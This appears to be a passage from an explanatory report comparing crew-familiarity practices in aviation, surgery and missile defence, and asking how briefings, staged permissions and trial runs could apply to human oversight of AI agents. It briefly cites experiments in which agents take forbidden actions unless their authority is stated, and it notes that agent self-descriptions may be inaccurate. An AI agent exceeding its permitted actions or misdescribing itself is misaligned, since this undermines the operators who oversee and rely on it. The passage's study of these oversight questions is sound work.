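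The NTSB suggested having the flying pilot make a deliberate mistake in the simulator, so that the other pilot had to notice it and object. It acknowledged that pilots might carry bad habits into real flights, but thought the benefits would outweigh the risk. It also suggested, without citing a trial, that simulator training in teamwork might be especially useful for crews who don't know each other.

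This training needs to be repeated. The NTSB quotes FAA guidance, based on NASA and FAA research, that improvements in pilots' attitudes tend to disappear without refresher courses.

### Introductions in the operating room

The World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist is designed partly for teams whose members don't know each other. The team goes through its 19 items in three stages: before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Just before the first cut, all team members introduce themselves by name and role. The surgeon then knows whom to ask for blood, for instance, and a junior nurse gets a chance to speak before having to raise anything difficult.

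The original trial (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared about 3,700 patients treated before eight hospitals around the world adopted the checklist with about 4,000 treated afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and major complications from 11.0% to 7.0%. The trial had no separate control group, so other improvements over the same period could explain some of the change.

A much larger study found little benefit. In 2014, Urbach and colleagues compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in Ontario, Canada, before and after the hospitals introduced checklists. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. A modest reduction in deaths remains possible. The Ontario hospitals had lower death rates to begin with, and some teams may have filled in the checklist without having the conversations it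 called for.

Neither study can show whether introductions help, because introductions are only one of the 19 items. The researchers also did not separate teams of strangers from teams whose members already knew each other's names.

### Similar missile systems, different training

Training and official guidance can lead people to use similar automation in very different ways. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares two US air defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS. Both track incoming aircraft and missiles. Both can either identify a target and leave the decision to fire to a person, or fire automatically unless a person intervenes.

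| | Army: Patriot | Navy: AEGIS |
|---|---|---|
| Official approach | Automatic firing mode by default | Preference for human decisions |
| Training and staffing | Training criticised as rote drills | Several sailors help identify each target, and training material warns of equipment faults |
| Fatal error | Shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, killing three people | Shot down an airliner in 1988, killing nearly 300 |

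Kahn and colleagues conclude that Patriot crews had learned to trust the system too much. That trust rested partly on Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War. In some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was not in its fully automatic mode, and a person approved an attack on a target the system had misidentified.

The Navy's preference for human judgement did not prevent a worse disaster in 1988, when the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 while fighting Iranian vessels. AEGIS had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. Distrust of a machine doesn't necessarily make people cautious. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft might be faulty, but told crews to assume that a contact was an enemy if it didn't respond correctly and time was short.

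These cases can't show which approach is safer, because there were very few accidents and the systems had different missions. They also give mixed evidence for the first-pairing hypothesis. The *Vincennes* was one of the first ships with AEGIS, so unfamiliarity may have contributed, although Kahn and colleagues emphasise the extreme stress. The Patriot errors seem to have resulted more from trust built up over years.

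### What could carry over to AI agents?

The easiest routine to copy is the opening briefing. An operator and an agent could first agree on terms (such as whether the day or the month comes first in a date), which actions need approval, who can give it, and how to stop the work. The agent would then repeat the main points back, as doctors do in I-PASS. In the maze experiments, one opening message from a strong model helped weak models work together. Sun and colleagues' experiments suggest that clearly stating the limits of an agent's authority can stop forbidden actions. Neither set of experiments compared new pairs with practised ones.

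Some software already lets agents introduce themselves. Under Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google released in 2025, an agent publishes an "agent card" that lists its name, version, contact details and skills. The card resembles a surgeon's introduction by name and role, but it doesn't describe the agent's habits, such as whether it asks before deleting a file or how it handles an ambiguous instruction. A pilot's licence doesn't describe habits either, but airlines standardise those through their procedures, whereas A2A standardises messages and leaves each developer to decide how an agent does its work. The protocol also lets an agent mark a task as waiting for more input, but this helps only if the agent recognises that it needs to ask.

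An agent's card may also be wrong. The first officer of Continental Flight 1713 had been dismissed from his previous job because he could not pass a flying test, but Continental's background check rated his earlier work "very good" and recorded that he had left voluntarily. New partners would have more reason to trust a card that included independent test results. None of the studies discussed here measured whether agent cards prevent harm.

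Operators can also widen an agent's permissions step by step, much as the FAA limits a new first officer's takeoffs. Let h(n) be the risk of harm on a pair's nth task, F the loss if the agent has full permissions, R the smaller loss if its permissions are restricted, and c the cost of the restriction per task. The restriction is worth keeping as long as:

h(n) × (F − R) > c

If F is $10,000, R is $100 and c is $50, the operator should keep the restriction until the risk falls below about 0.5%. To show with 95% confidence that the risk is that low, using the pair's record alone, the operator would need about 600 tasks without harm. An operator who grants full access after 20 good tasks is therefore relying on other evidence or guessing.

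Restrictions can also delay the practice that a newcomer needs. Alaska Airlines objected that the FAA's limits would prevent new first officers from landing at 30% of its airports. The FAA replied that they could gain this experience after their first 100 hours. But a first officer who waits until then to land on snow will still be doing it for the first time. Similarly, an agent that has only read files may be no better prepared to delete them than when it started.

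Trial runs let a new operator and agent practice without the danger. The agent could work on copies of real files while the operator reviews what it would have done. Aviation experience suggests that the operator should take an active part. Before 1995, a new first officer could meet the requirement for supervised experience by watching from a spare seat. The NTSB warned that some might first handle the controls of a real plane on a full passenger flight, and the FAA stopped counting observation toward the requirement. Developers could also plant dangerous actions in a trial for the operator to catch, like the deliberate mistakes the NTSB proposed. The studies discussed here did not test whether this would make operators of AI agents safer.

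Telling people that a developer has replaced a model is useful, but it may not change what they do. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars because drivers could misuse the automated steering, and updated their software to add alerts and checks. Kahn and colleagues note that Tesla gave drivers an optional written summary but no training, and that US regulators opened a new investigation four months later. They recommend explaining to existing users any departure from a familiar design. For an AI agent, the developer could list the kinds of task on which the new model behaves differently, and the operator could restrict the agent's permissions again for a while. There is no direct evidence that this proposal reduces harm.

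### What the law requires of overseers

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret their output, override or stop them, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

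These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include the three examples above, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives a new start date of 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives a date of 2 August 2028.

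Systems on the market before the Annex III deadline will be covered only if someone substantially modifies them later, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Replacing the model inside an older system might count as a substantial modification.

Neither article sets a minimum number of hours, requires practice before an overseer handles real cases, or imposes stricter limits on new pairings. An organisation could probably comply by giving people good general training and then assigning them to a system they have never used. Many everyday agents, such as coding assistants, usually fall outside the high-risk category.

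### Do routines fail when they matter most?

Standard routines cover only the situations their designers expected, but people may most need to know each other when something unexpected happens. In the NASA simulator study, crews who had recently flown together coped better with a demanding fault, which gives this some support.

Flight 1713 supports the objection only in part. In the last 30 seconds, the captain made the standard callouts, including "V1" and "rotate", but none concerned how fast the nose was rising. The more basic failure involved a danger that Continental had foreseen. Its procedures required another wing inspection if 20 minutes had passed since deicing in snow. The pilots never mentioned ice on the wings during the 27-minute wait, though they chatted about unrelated matters for nearly three minutes. A callout after 20 minutes might have helped them more than knowing each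 other better.

The delay came partly from a misunderstanding that standard radio procedures did not prevent. The crew had gone to be deiced without telling the controllers. When they later asked to taxi "from the ice pad", the controller missed the word "from" and thought they were still at the gate. Another controller then told them to taxi to the pad they were already on. The crew asked for clarification, but the reply was about which planes to follow, so neither side noticed the mistake. Repeating the aircraft's position back would have been a simple form of grounding, or checking that both sides understood the same thing.

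Fixed pairings would mean that more pilots fly with someone they know, but they would make scheduling considerably less flexible. Suppose 10% of an airline's pilots have fewer than 75 hours on a type. With random pairing, both pilots would be inexperienced in only 1% of pairs, so the FAA's rule would seldom force a change. With fixed pairs, if each pilot were unavailable on 5% of days, almost 10% of pairs would be missing someone on any given day. The airline would then have to cancel the flight or bring in a stranger.

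Even the FAA's milder rule had disputed costs. The FAA estimated that 76 airlines would each spend about $1,300 on programming to avoid banned pairings. But Northwest Airlines expected to pay about $4 million, largely because its union agreements required it to compensate pilots who lost flights to colleagues in training. The FAA replied that better scheduling could avoid this expense.

Fixed pairings should be easier to maintain with AI agents, because a developer can save an agent's memory of an operator and run another copy whenever the operator needs it. The operator would rarely have to work with an unfamiliar agent, but might gradually check the familiar one less carefully, as the code reviewers seemed to do.
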